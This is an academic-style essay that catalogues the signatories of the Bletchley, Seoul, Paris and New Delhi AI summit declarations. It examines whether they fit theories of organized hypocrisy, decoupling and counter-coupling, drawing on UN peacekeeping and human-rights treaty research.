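# Organized hypocrisy and ritual cooperation in the AI summit declarations

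## What did governments sign at the AI summits?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. At each one, governments endorsed at least one summit declaration, a joint statement in which they promised to cooperate on AI. The declarations are not legally binding. Over the same years, several of these governments were spending heavily to lead in AI.

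Scholars of organizations and of international relations have long studied gaps between talk and action. Some use the term organized hypocrisy for a gap that lasts because it helps an organization, or a system of states, survive conflicting demands. Applying that idea to the summits first requires knowing which governments endorsed what. Press reports give different numbers of signatories and often treat separate documents as one.

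### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. The official text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Governments are commonly said to have "signed" the declaration, but the term is loose, because the list appears under the words "The countries represented were" and the text has no signature block like a treaty's.

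The governments affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric and responsible, and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together, to write risk-based policies that could differ by country, and to meet again in 2024.

The Bletchley governments were mainly concerned about harm from frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with certain narrow systems that could do harm. Under this definition, a frontier model from 2023 drops out of the category once newer models overtake it. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, has nearly the same definition for the following summit.

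Two other documents from Bletchley are easy to mistake for the declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain alone, as chair. The other is an arrangement for testing new models before and after release. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, ten countries and the EU agreed to it together with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not one of the ten. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration six months later, so a smaller group without China existed from the start.

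### Seoul, May 2024

The AI Seoul Summit, held largely by video link on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three documents with similar names. Leaders endorsed one, ministers endorsed another, and companies made the third.

The Seoul Declaration is the leaders' text. Heads of state and government met on the first day of the summit, co-chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the EU and ten countries as endorsers: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". They also backed the new AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models and study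 their risks. In an annex, they stated their intent to link the institutes' scientific work across borders.

On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Compared with the Bletchley list, Brazil, China and Ireland are missing, and Mexico and New Zealand are new. The ministers were more specific than the leaders. They planned to identify thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and gave as examples a model that could help non-state actors build chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders'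 text, its annex and the ministers' text on one page, and confirms both signatory counts.

Sixteen AI companies, not governments, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, and the British and South Korean governments announced them. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classes them as a private-sector proposal in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations have joined since, including some on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In their own declaration, the leaders at Seoul only "note" the commitments, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging that they exist without adopting them.

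### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The signatories set priorities such as narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. Nine countries launched a platform for public-interest AI. The statement does not use the word "frontier" and has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

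A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". A government's actions on military AI therefore cannot contradict the statement, which limits the grounds for a charge of hypocrisy.

Most of the confusion is over the number of Paris signatories, partly because of a clerical error. The Élysée's first English release, on 11 February, numbered 58 countries but listed Estonia twice, so it named only 57. It also listed 15 organisations, from the UN to the AI company Hugging Face. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has the same list, including the duplicate. The Élysée's French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), drops the second Estonia, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission. That makes 58 countries and 60 signatories, and the copy that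 the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published has the same names. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) correctly gives 58 countries. Global Relay's *From AI safety to AI action* gives 60 because it counts the two organisations as countries.

A few governments may have signed late. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more names might follow in the hours after the event, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* lists 63 signatories, 61 of them countries. The safest figure is 58, from the official lists, and 61 is a probable later total.

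The Paris list is about twice as long as Bletchley's, but this overstates how many new countries took part, because 21 of the 36 countries added are EU member states that had been present at Bletchley only through the EU. Six of the original 28 countries are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US. The press wrote almost entirely about the last two. The US did not immediately explain its absence, and a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would only sign what served its national interest.

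### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit took place on 18 and 19 February 2026, during a longer week of events. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact appeared on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bhavsar (2026) reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that the US, China and the UK endorsed it.

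The declaration has seven headings, which the Indian hosts called "Chakras". They include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, AI for science, and "secure & trusted AI" (The Patriot, 2026). The endorsers agreed that the benefits of AI should reach all of humanity and affirmed respect for national sovereignty. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the contents as voluntary principles.

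The Indian government announced 88 endorsers. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said these were 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so headlines about "88 countries" are wrong. The two organisations are evidently the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, since both appear in the partial list in The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), though the 81 in that headline matches no official count. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit closed, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations. This explains the 91 endorsers in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) and the "89 countries and the EU" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), which omits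 only the UN agency.

The Pioneer reported that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, so roughly a quarter of those present did not endorse the text. The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* noted that Taiwan, a major chip producer, and Pakistan are not on the list of endorsers. The list does include Iran and Myanmar.

| Text | Date | Endorsers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
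| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; probably 61 countries later | no | no | yes |
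| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | 86 countries and 2 organisations; later 89 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |

The first and last declarations are the only ones that both the US and China, the two leading powers in AI, signed. At Seoul and Paris, only one of the two countries signed anything. Any argument that a declaration gave both of them political cover must therefore rely on the first or last one.

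### What "non-binding" means

All five are soft law, meaning written norms that states endorse without legal obligation. Breaking a treaty is a wrong under international law, for which the other parties can demand redress. A government can ignore a summit declaration without committing such a wrong or even announcing that it has changed its mind.

The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) classed the Paris statement that member states had approved as an "NBI", Council shorthand for a non-binding instrument. The vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. A year later the Council circulated a draft for New Delhi, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that left the number of participating countries blank. In both cases diplomats had largely settled the wording before the leaders met.

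The Seoul Ministerial Statement refers to both binding and non-binding commitments. The ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds its parties regardless of the statement. Their plan to identify risk thresholds, which appears a few paragraphs later, is not legally binding.

No court or penalty enforces the declarations, so a government that disregards one has little to fear except losing trust, standing or support when others see what it did. If that loss would be close to zero, signing carries almost no risk.

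### From Safety to Impact, and on to Geneva

The names of the summits changed along with their contents. At Bletchley the governments looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that title. In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Before the Paris summit, the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* listed three objectives: wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less damage to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Global Relay, a compliance company, saw the Paris summit as a shift from worrying about regulation to investing in innovation. The New Delhi meeting was called the AI Impact Summit. Governments made this shift publicly, in the titles of their own meetings, which fits poorly with the idea that they were hiding a change of priorities behind constant talk of safety.

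Switzerland will host the next summit, as President Guy Parmelin offered in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Geneva AI Summit will run on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre, back to back with a UN-led conference on practical uses of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swiss officials want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global talks on AI governance (Rediff, *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027*, 2026). Their motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. In mid-September 2026, federal councillor Albert Rösti predicted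 that the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

### The puzzle

While diplomats drafted these texts, other parts of the same governments were pursuing frontier AI competition, meaning policies intended to help their country lead or catch up in frontier AI. These policies usually involve public money, computing power (chips and data centres), export controls that keep advanced chips from rivals, and lighter rules for domestic companies. The term does not cover rivalry between companies, although governments often take sides in it.

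The two activities overlapped. When the UK government announced the companies' safety commitments at Seoul, it spoke of managing AI risks "so we can seize its transformative potential for economic growth". Fortune judged that the week in New Delhi brought a great deal of investment but few binding commitments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that some companies and countries were "racing ahead with record investments" while most developing nations were left out.

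The US and China resolved at Bletchley to work together on the risks of frontier AI, competed over frontier AI for more than two years, and then endorsed another cooperative text in New Delhi. Perhaps neither saw any conflict, since a promise to cooperate on risk need not be a promise to slow down. The declarations may also have been useful to them because the texts did not restrict what either country did, and the cooperative wording let both compete without damaging their reputations.

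## What does "organized hypocrisy" mean?

The suggestion that cooperative wording made competition easier is a version of an argument that sociologists and organization theorists developed in the 1970s and 1980s while writing about schools, hospitals and Swedish local governments. Political scientists later applied it to states and to bodies such as the United Nations, and the term "organized hypocrisy" gained a second meaning. In the older meaning, an organization satisfies conflicting demands by saying one thing and doing another, often without anyone planning it. In the newer one, rulers profess a norm and knowingly break it when that suits them.

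### Decoupling

Modern organizations have many departments, policies and procedures. The standard explanation, which goes back to Max Weber's work on bureaucracy, was that these coordinate complicated work better than anything else. Field research did not support this well, because researchers kept finding that staff broke rules, managers never carried out many of their decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything. If formal structure does little to steer the work, some other benefit must explain why organizations keep adding to it.

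In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that the benefit is legitimacy, meaning acceptance as a proper organization of its kind. Society has settled ideas about what a respectable company or hospital must have. They called these ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work, not that they are false. A No Smoking sign protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. Econometric forecasts that no one reads or believes can still reassure investors, and managers can point to them as proof of prudence when a plan fails. On this account, organizations that adopt the expected forms attract support and survive longer, whether or not the forms improve the work.

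The expected forms can also get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and different parts of society expect incompatible things. An organization that refused to go along would lose support. If it followed every rule rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, its staff and clients would soon become disillusioned. Admitting that its structure does not fit its work would destroy the legitimacy it wanted, and promising reform would imply that its present structure is wrong. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations have a more stable solution, called decoupling, in which they keep the formal policy but let practice differ from it. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not inspect it closely. They keep goals vague and collect little data on results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates.

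Trustees, accrediting bodies and government agencies help to keep this going. They mostly accept credentials and stated goals at face value, because a close inspection would imply that they doubted the organization's good faith. Meyer and Rowan called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They declined to judge whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly. They offered propositions and illustrations, and left the testing to others.

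A summit declaration could do for a government what the No Smoking sign does for a company. By signing, the government shows that it takes the dangers of AI as seriously as a responsible state should, without having to change its AI policy.

### Talk, decisions and action

A government faces less consistent demands than a company that sells one product to one kind of customer, because it cannot choose its citizens, who may want better services without higher taxes. Nils Brunsson's *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) draws on several studies of Swedish municipalities to explain how organizations cope with inconsistent demands.

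He argued that an organization can win support with three kinds of output: talk (what its members say and write), decisions, and products, which he called actions in later work. Talk and decisions are easy to make inconsistent, but products are hard to make inconsistent because a building or a service takes many people working to one plan. Organizations facing conflicting demands therefore tend to satisfy some people with talk, others with decisions and others with action, and he called this hypocrisy.

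His main example is a city whose voters wanted large investments but which had money for only one. In an election year the leading politicians ranked a new school first among 44 projects, and during the campaign they promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election the same politicians drew up a new list that put the school next to last, just above a project the city had formally approved before the election. The budget, a month later, left out both and funded four others, two from the top of the new list and two from near the bottom. Over the following year the city carried out only one of the four, a new town hall. The school's supporters had received a first-place ranking and a campaign promise, and supporters of several other projects had received a formal decision or a line in the budget, but only the town hall's supporters saw their project built.

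Organized hypocrisy doesn't require anyone to lie, because different people produce an organization's talk, decisions and products. Councillors speak for their voters. A budget is a compromise between those who want to spend and those who want to limit spending, and officials may then spend more or less than the budget allows. Even one person may act differently in different roles. In a town that Brunsson calls Runtown, some politicians voted for a measure in the municipal executive and against it in the full council, because they thought the executive existed to get things done and the council to air disagreements.

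The school is an imperfect example of hypocrisy without insincerity. The same politicians wrote both lists, with an election in between, so a voter could reasonably suspect that they never meant the promise. Brunsson does not report what they believed. He bases his argument that no one need be insincere on his general account of how organizations divide up their work.

Organizations can separate talk from action in several ways. Runtown alternated between periods of open quarrelling, when it got almost nothing done, and periods of agreement, when it acted. Local governments can quarrel over taxes and welfare payments, which take only a vote to change, while seeking consensus on city planning. They can negotiate with companies in closed committees and debate in public before elections, or leave the talking to elected bodies and the work to administrators. This last arrangement most resembles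 the AI summits, where diplomats negotiated texts while other officials dealt with chips, data centres and subsidies. A government divided this way could sign a cooperative declaration and compete hard without any official contradicting himself.

### Counter-coupling

In plain decoupling, words and deeds have little to do with each other. Brunsson also made the stronger claim that talk in one direction makes action in the opposite direction easier. He had noticed that socialist governments often seem to hold down wage increases more easily than conservative ones. The government that took the most Swedish industry into public ownership was also a liberal one, in office in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule. He suggested, but did not test, that a contrary ideology may secure the support that a controversial policy would otherwise lose.

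He put the claim more exactly in 2003, in a passage that Lipson (2006) quotes in *Dilemmas of Global Governance*: "talk or decisions in one direction decrease the likelihood of corresponding actions". Actions in one direction also make matching talk less likely. Lipson, a political scientist, named this relation counter-coupling. Counter-coupling occurs because a promise or a formal decision satisfies the people who demand that an organization do something. They stop pressing, and the organization is freer to do nothing, or to do the opposite.

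The literature has often blurred this with decoupling. According to Lipson, Brunsson, in *The Organization of Hypocrisy*, first described the relation without separating it from decoupling, and made the distinction explicit only in the introduction to the second edition. What separates them is what would have happened without the promise:

| Relation between words and deeds | Effect of a promise on the promised action | Without the promise |
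|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coupling | makes it more likely | the organization would do less of what it promised |
| Decoupling | none | the organization would behave as it does now |
| Counter-coupling | makes it less likely | the organization would meet more resistance to doing the opposite |

Under both decoupling and counter-coupling, an observer sees conduct that contradicts words, so a list of broken promises cannot show counter-coupling. Showing it requires evidence that somebody was pressing for action, that the words satisfied them, and that the contrary action would otherwise have met more resistance. The same evidence is needed to establish whether cooperative wording let governments pursue frontier AI competition without harming their reputations, since that is a question about counter-coupling.

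*Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* (2017), a management essay, adds "reverse coupling", in which an organization's ambitious talk leads it to take actions that counteract the talk and so compensate for it. For instance, a government might increase its AI spending because it had just signed a cautious declaration and wanted to reassure its industry.

### Sovereignty and the two logics

The second meaning of organized hypocrisy comes from the study of sovereignty. By convention, states have held exclusive authority within their own borders since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. In *Sovereignty*, Stephen Krasner (1999) argued that rulers have broken this principle throughout its history without giving it up. For example, other powers imposed minority rights on newly created states after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions on domestic policy to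 its loans. Krasner called this combination of a longstanding norm and frequent violations "organized hypocrisy".

To explain the combination, he borrowed James March and Johan Olsen's distinction between two ways of choosing. In a logic of consequences, people choose whatever will best satisfy their preferences. In a logic of appropriateness, they choose what the rules and their role and identity require in the situation. A ruler thinking of invading a neighbour reasons by consequences when asking what there is to gain and lose, and by appropriateness when asking whether a law-abiding state may invade at all. The book's "basic contention", Keohane (2010) recalls in *Stephen Krasner*, is that the logic of consequences dominates in international politics. When actors hold different norms, force can always decide the outcome ("clubs can always be trump").

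In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) gave several reasons for organized hypocrisy. International norms, such as human rights and non-intervention, contradict each other. No authority above states enforces them, and strong states can coerce weak ones. Rulers also depend on supporters at home, who may not share the norms that foreign governments profess. Krasner concluded that organized hypocrisy is "irresistible" for leaders who answer to several groups at once.

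Krasner's *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2010) adds that the gap between principle and behaviour lasts partly because the actors who matter have had no incentive to narrow it. He thought this could change if the most powerful states faced a threat to their core security that the existing rules could not accommodate. States might then break the rules even more, or rewrite them, and he considered neither outcome better than the hypocrisy.

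Krasner credits Brunsson with the idea but applies it to a different kind of actor. Brunsson describes an organization whose loosely connected parts can produce inconsistency without anyone intending it. Krasner describes a ruler, usually a head of government, who wants to stay in power and knowingly breaks the norm. Such a ruler decouples symbols from practice, affirming the norm while acting on power and interest. In his later work, Brunsson argues that saying one thing makes it easier to do the opposite.

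Brunsson and Krasner also count different things as hypocrisy. Brunsson looks for a mismatch among one organization's talk, decisions and products. Krasner looks for breaches of a general norm, which need not involve deceit or even a victim. A government that accepts IMF conditions compromises its autonomy openly and by agreement, but Krasner still counts that as a departure from the sovereign state model, just as he counts the Soviet Union's imposition of communist regimes on its satellites.

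Lipson noticed that neither author had addressed these differences. He proposed using Krasner's version for decisions by a small, coherent group, as in national security policy, and Brunsson's for international organizations, whose members have conflicting aims. The AI summits involve both kinds of actor, since many governments jointly produce a declaration, while one leader and a few advisers can decide to restrict chip exports. Krasner's definition fits the summits awkwardly in one respect, because the norms he described had lasted for generations and the oldest summit declaration dates from November 2023.

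A third version combines the two. Jennifer Sterling-Folker, whose study of American foreign economic policy Lipson quotes, found that US leaders in political trouble at home discover that gestures toward international cooperation deflect the pressure on them. The gestures work so well that the leaders never make the real adjustment. These leaders are calculating, as in Krasner, but their words also relieve the pressure to act, as in Brunsson's counter-coupling. Her version comes closest to the charge that governments used AI declarations as cover.

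### From peacekeeping to nuclear weapons

Lipson defines organized hypocrisy as a persistent inconsistency between what an organization says and does, caused by a conflict between the norms and the material pressures around it. His fullest examples come from UN peacekeeping. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the Security Council voted to enlarge a peacekeeping mission that had shrunk to almost nothing, but member states then declined to send the troops. The political scientist Michael Barnett, on whom Lipson relies, argued that the Council's resolutions and endless meetings also helped hide its reluctance to act.

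In Bosnia, the Council declared Srebrenica and five other cities "safe areas". The UN commander had estimated that deterring attacks on them would take 34,000 troops, but the Council authorized 7,600. Bosnian Serb forces later overran Srebrenica and massacred thousands of its men and boys. Lipson argues that the resolutions on Rwanda and Bosnia defused the pressure for a real intervention, which would make them cases of counter-coupling. He thinks it unlikely that the Council simply overestimated how well a few UN soldiers would deter an attacker, because Serb forces had already defied UN troops escorting aid convoys.

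The Bosnian case meets many of the conditions for counter-coupling. The French government was under heavy pressure to intervene, pressure was building in Britain, and the safe areas were a visible response. But it is still a guess that Western governments would have sent enough troops if the Council had passed no resolution.

Organized hypocrisy can also make an organization more effective. In this case, the UN acted more forcefully than its language suggested. Under the traditional principles, peacekeepers need the consent of the parties, stay impartial and use force only in self-defence. In March 2005, after the killing of nine Bangladeshi peacekeepers, UN troops in eastern Congo attacked a militia with armoured vehicles and helicopter support and killed as many as 60 fighters. The Security Council welcomed the mission's "robust action". At a General Assembly committee the same year, many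 delegations insisted that peacekeepers strictly observe the traditional principles. Lipson suggests that reaffirming the principles satisfied their defenders and so made room for operations that broke them. He does not commit to calling this either decoupling or counter-coupling, and he has no evidence that the operations would have met more resistance if the delegations had kept quiet. In *Peacekeeping* (2007), Lipson went on to ask how far the UN's peacekeeping reforms were themselves organized hypocrisy.

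Other scholars found similar gaps in economic institutions. Catherine Weaver studied the World Bank, which, in Lipson's summary, has announced reforms that it did not carry out. Richard Steinberg wrote about trade negotiations, where governments profess sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing, while the agenda and decisions reflect the members' relative power. Unlike a failure to carry out reforms, this gap between the official and actual ways of making decisions could exist at an AI summit even if every government kept the commitments it had signed.

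Of Lipson's examples, the nuclear one is the closest to a rivalry over a dangerous technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 recognizes five states as nuclear powers and commits them, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They repeated that commitment at review conferences in 1995 and 2000. When Lipson wrote, all five were planning to keep their arsenals for decades, and several were developing new missiles or submarines. Yet he argued that the promise did good, because developing countries would have found it politically difficult to join the treaty without it, and the treaty has helped to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 2005 the United States declined to acknowledge the disarmament steps agreed in 2000, and he worried that it was endangering the treaty by no longer keeping up the hypocrisy.

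American officials denied any breach. Stephen Rademaker, then an assistant secretary of state, called the US record "unassailable" and pointed to cuts in the arsenal. His defence works only if disarmament means having fewer weapons, not none. The nuclear powers were arguing over a binding treaty with a stated goal, whereas the AI summit declarations are non-binding and leave governments more room to deny that they made a particular promise.

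### Objections to the concept

Governments rarely do everything they say, so "organized hypocrisy" may fit any gap between words and deeds. The political theorist Ruth Grant distinguished hypocrisy, which is professing principles one has no intention of following, from failing to live up to one's ideals, which is human nature. Suzanne Dovi tried to make such a distinction usable by separating "vicious hypocrites", who deceive others for gain when they could have acted differently, from "tragic compromisers", who must break one sincere principle to honour another. Lipson discusses both accounts and shows how hard Dovi's distinction is to apply. She considered American policy in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign hypocritical, while he considers it a clear case of tragic compromise.

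His own solution is to set sincerity aside, because he argues that an organization may have no single mind to be sincere or insincere. This avoids quarrels over motives but makes the concept very broad. Organized hypocrisy then differs from ordinary failure only in that it persists and involves conflicting pressures, which nearly every government faces all the time. Counter-coupling is less open to this objection because it is a causal claim that words weaken resistance to the contrary action, and it is wrong if they had no such effect.

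Krasner's version has also been criticized on different grounds, for underrating the influence of norms. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, objected that Krasner collected violations of sovereignty without comparing them with cases where states respected it. Every year, more than 190 states run their own schools, taxes, courts and armies, mostly without interference. If these cases were counted, compliance might far outweigh violation. Krasner had anticipated the objection and replied that he had looked where violations were plausible, such as in major peace treaties, and had found them in every case. Philpott answered that this left most of the world's states out of the comparison.

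Leaving out compliance also hides motives. A government may keep to a norm because it thinks this right, because stable rules serve its interests, or because it never wanted to do anything else, and evidence about violations does not show which. Philpott noted that, by Krasner's account, some states sign human rights accords to follow a "script of modernity", which looks like a logic of appropriateness. A study of the AI summits that listed only subsidies and export controls would repeat the error. To avoid it, the study would also have to count the promises that governments kept, including any talk that later changed what they did.

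Philpott thought Krasner had missed something more basic, that norms of sovereignty define what a state is and who may claim to be one, as well as restraining states. Players in a casual basketball game often break the rules, but without those rules they wouldn't be playing basketball. By ignoring this, Philpott wrote, Krasner could explain hypocrisy "but not why it has been organized", that is, why rulers keep returning to a norm they so often break.

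Keohane, who is more sympathetic, doubts that Krasner can do without norms even on his own terms. Krasner distinguishes control, which force can secure, from authority, which is a right that others recognize. Authority depends on what people believe to be legitimate, so rulers who want it have to care about those beliefs, even if they act only out of self-interest. The same holds for a government that signs an AI declaration purely for its own advantage. It benefits from signing only if other people take the declaration seriously, and those people are also the most likely to object when the government ignores it.

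## What do theories of symbolic compliance and ritual add?

The evidence for organized hypocrisy comes mostly from single cases, such as Brunsson's Swedish towns and the UN in Bosnia, and in a single case nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise. Human rights treaties offer a better test because governments joined them in different years, some never joined, and outside observers have rated most governments' conduct every year for decades. Researchers can check whether governments behaved differently after joining.

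A government practises symbolic compliance when it shows adherence to a rule without changing the conduct the rule governs, for example by joining a treaty and carrying on as before. Scholars of ritual explain empty-looking agreements differently. They think people may value a ceremony for itself, or because it holds a group together, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

### Two studies of human rights treaties

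In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2002) assembled records on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament. She distinguished compliance from effectiveness. A country complies if it behaves as a treaty requires, for whatever reason. The treaty is effective only if the country behaves better than it would have without ratifying it (formally accepting it as binding).

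Countries that had ratified generally scored better on compliance than the rest, but often only slightly. On a five-point torture scale, where 1 means little or no torture, countries in the UN's Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and countries outside it 2.76. Some governments with bad records had also joined readily. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 85 per cent of those at one of the lower levels of recorded genocide and less than 10 per cent of those at a much higher level.

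Such averages cannot show whether the treaties work, because a rich democracy may both ratify more treaties and torture fewer people. Hathaway therefore built a statistical model that predicted each country's rating from its rating the year before and from its wealth, level of democracy, population, wars and other conditions. She then tested whether adding the number of years since ratification improved the prediction. For the treaties open to all countries, adding it usually made no significant difference. Where it did, ratifying countries had worse ratings than the model predicted.

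Two of the harmful results depended on how the model was set up. The one for genocide was statistically significant only when the model included a separate adjustment for each country, and the one for torture only when the model left that adjustment out. Ratifying the American convention on torture, a regional treaty, was associated with more recorded torture in both versions. Full democracies were a partial exception. Those that had ratified the Genocide Convention or the convention on women's political rights did better than predicted, but those that had ratified the Convention against Torture did worse.

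Hathaway explained the results by arguing that treaties both create obligations meant to change conduct and let a government declare its position. If other countries reward the declaration and seldom check the conduct, a government can get the reward without changing what it does. She called ratification a "relatively costless step" that may relieve the pressure for difficult reforms. This is Brunsson's counter-coupling applied to treaties. The relief of pressure is her interpretation, however, because her data don't measure the pressure on each government before and after it ratified.

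As a contrast, she pointed to Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which countries agree not to restrict certain payments abroad. Compliance is easy to check, and the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that accepting the article affected how governments behaved. By this reasoning, a promise is most likely to be empty when outsiders want to hear it and cannot easily check whether it is kept.

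Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, used a similar method on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They counted how many of six main UN human rights treaties each state had ratified, and rated its use of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale. Guatemala, for example, ratified the first of the six in 1982 and all of them by 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

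In their main model, states that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, other things being equal. For an average autocracy with average links to international non-governmental organizations (NGOs), the predicted chance of widespread repression rose from 28 per cent with no treaties to 42 per cent with all six. For democracies, it rose from 18 to 30 per cent, which fits badly with the better results Hathaway found for some full democracies.

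They used the term "radical decoupling" for cases where a treaty has the opposite of its intended effect, and suggested two explanations. A government might use its treaty membership as a shield and repress more because of it, or its repression might have been getting worse anyway, with the treaty unable to stop it. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right. Only the first would be counter-coupling, so even a strong correlation between promises and worse conduct would not prove the central claim.

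Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found, more hopefully, that states whose citizens belonged to more international NGOs repressed less. For an average autocracy that had ratified none of the treaties, strong links to these NGOs lowered the predicted chance of widespread repression from 32 per cent to 24 per cent. They argued that activists use the principles written into treaties to embarrass governments, so even an empty promise can eventually cause trouble for the government that made it. They called this the "paradox of empty promises".

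The evidence for that last step is weaker than the name suggests. Their measure counted memberships in all international NGOs, not only those working on human rights. They also estimated the effects of treaties and NGOs separately and did not test whether activists achieved more where a government had ratified a treaty. They expected activists to have influence whether or not the government had ratified. The study therefore supports the view that links to international civil society are associated with less repression, but it does not show how much the signed promises contribute.

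In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer asked why governments with very bad human rights records join human rights treaties about as often as those with good ones. They argued that joining gives such governments an easy way to display commitment to the world's norms, even when they are unable or unwilling to follow them.

### Did the treaties really make things worse?

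Hathaway did not claim to have proved that treaties do harm. She accepted that her model might have missed a tendency for governments with worse records to ratify, and that observers might know more about abuses in countries that had ratified. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks pressed these objections in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003). They doubted that a treaty's effects begin at ratification, since a government may reform its laws in order to ratify, and the improvement then counts as part of its record before ratification. They also warned that a government can look more abusive when it becomes more open, because more of its abuses come to light.

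Christopher Fariss's more damaging argument about the ratings, in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, is that the organizations that monitor human rights have come to expect more of governments over time, so they later gave bad ratings to conduct they would once have rated as middling. Countries also ratified more treaties over the same decades, so stricter reporting could make it look as though treaties led to abuse. After adjusting the data for the changing standard, he found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights.

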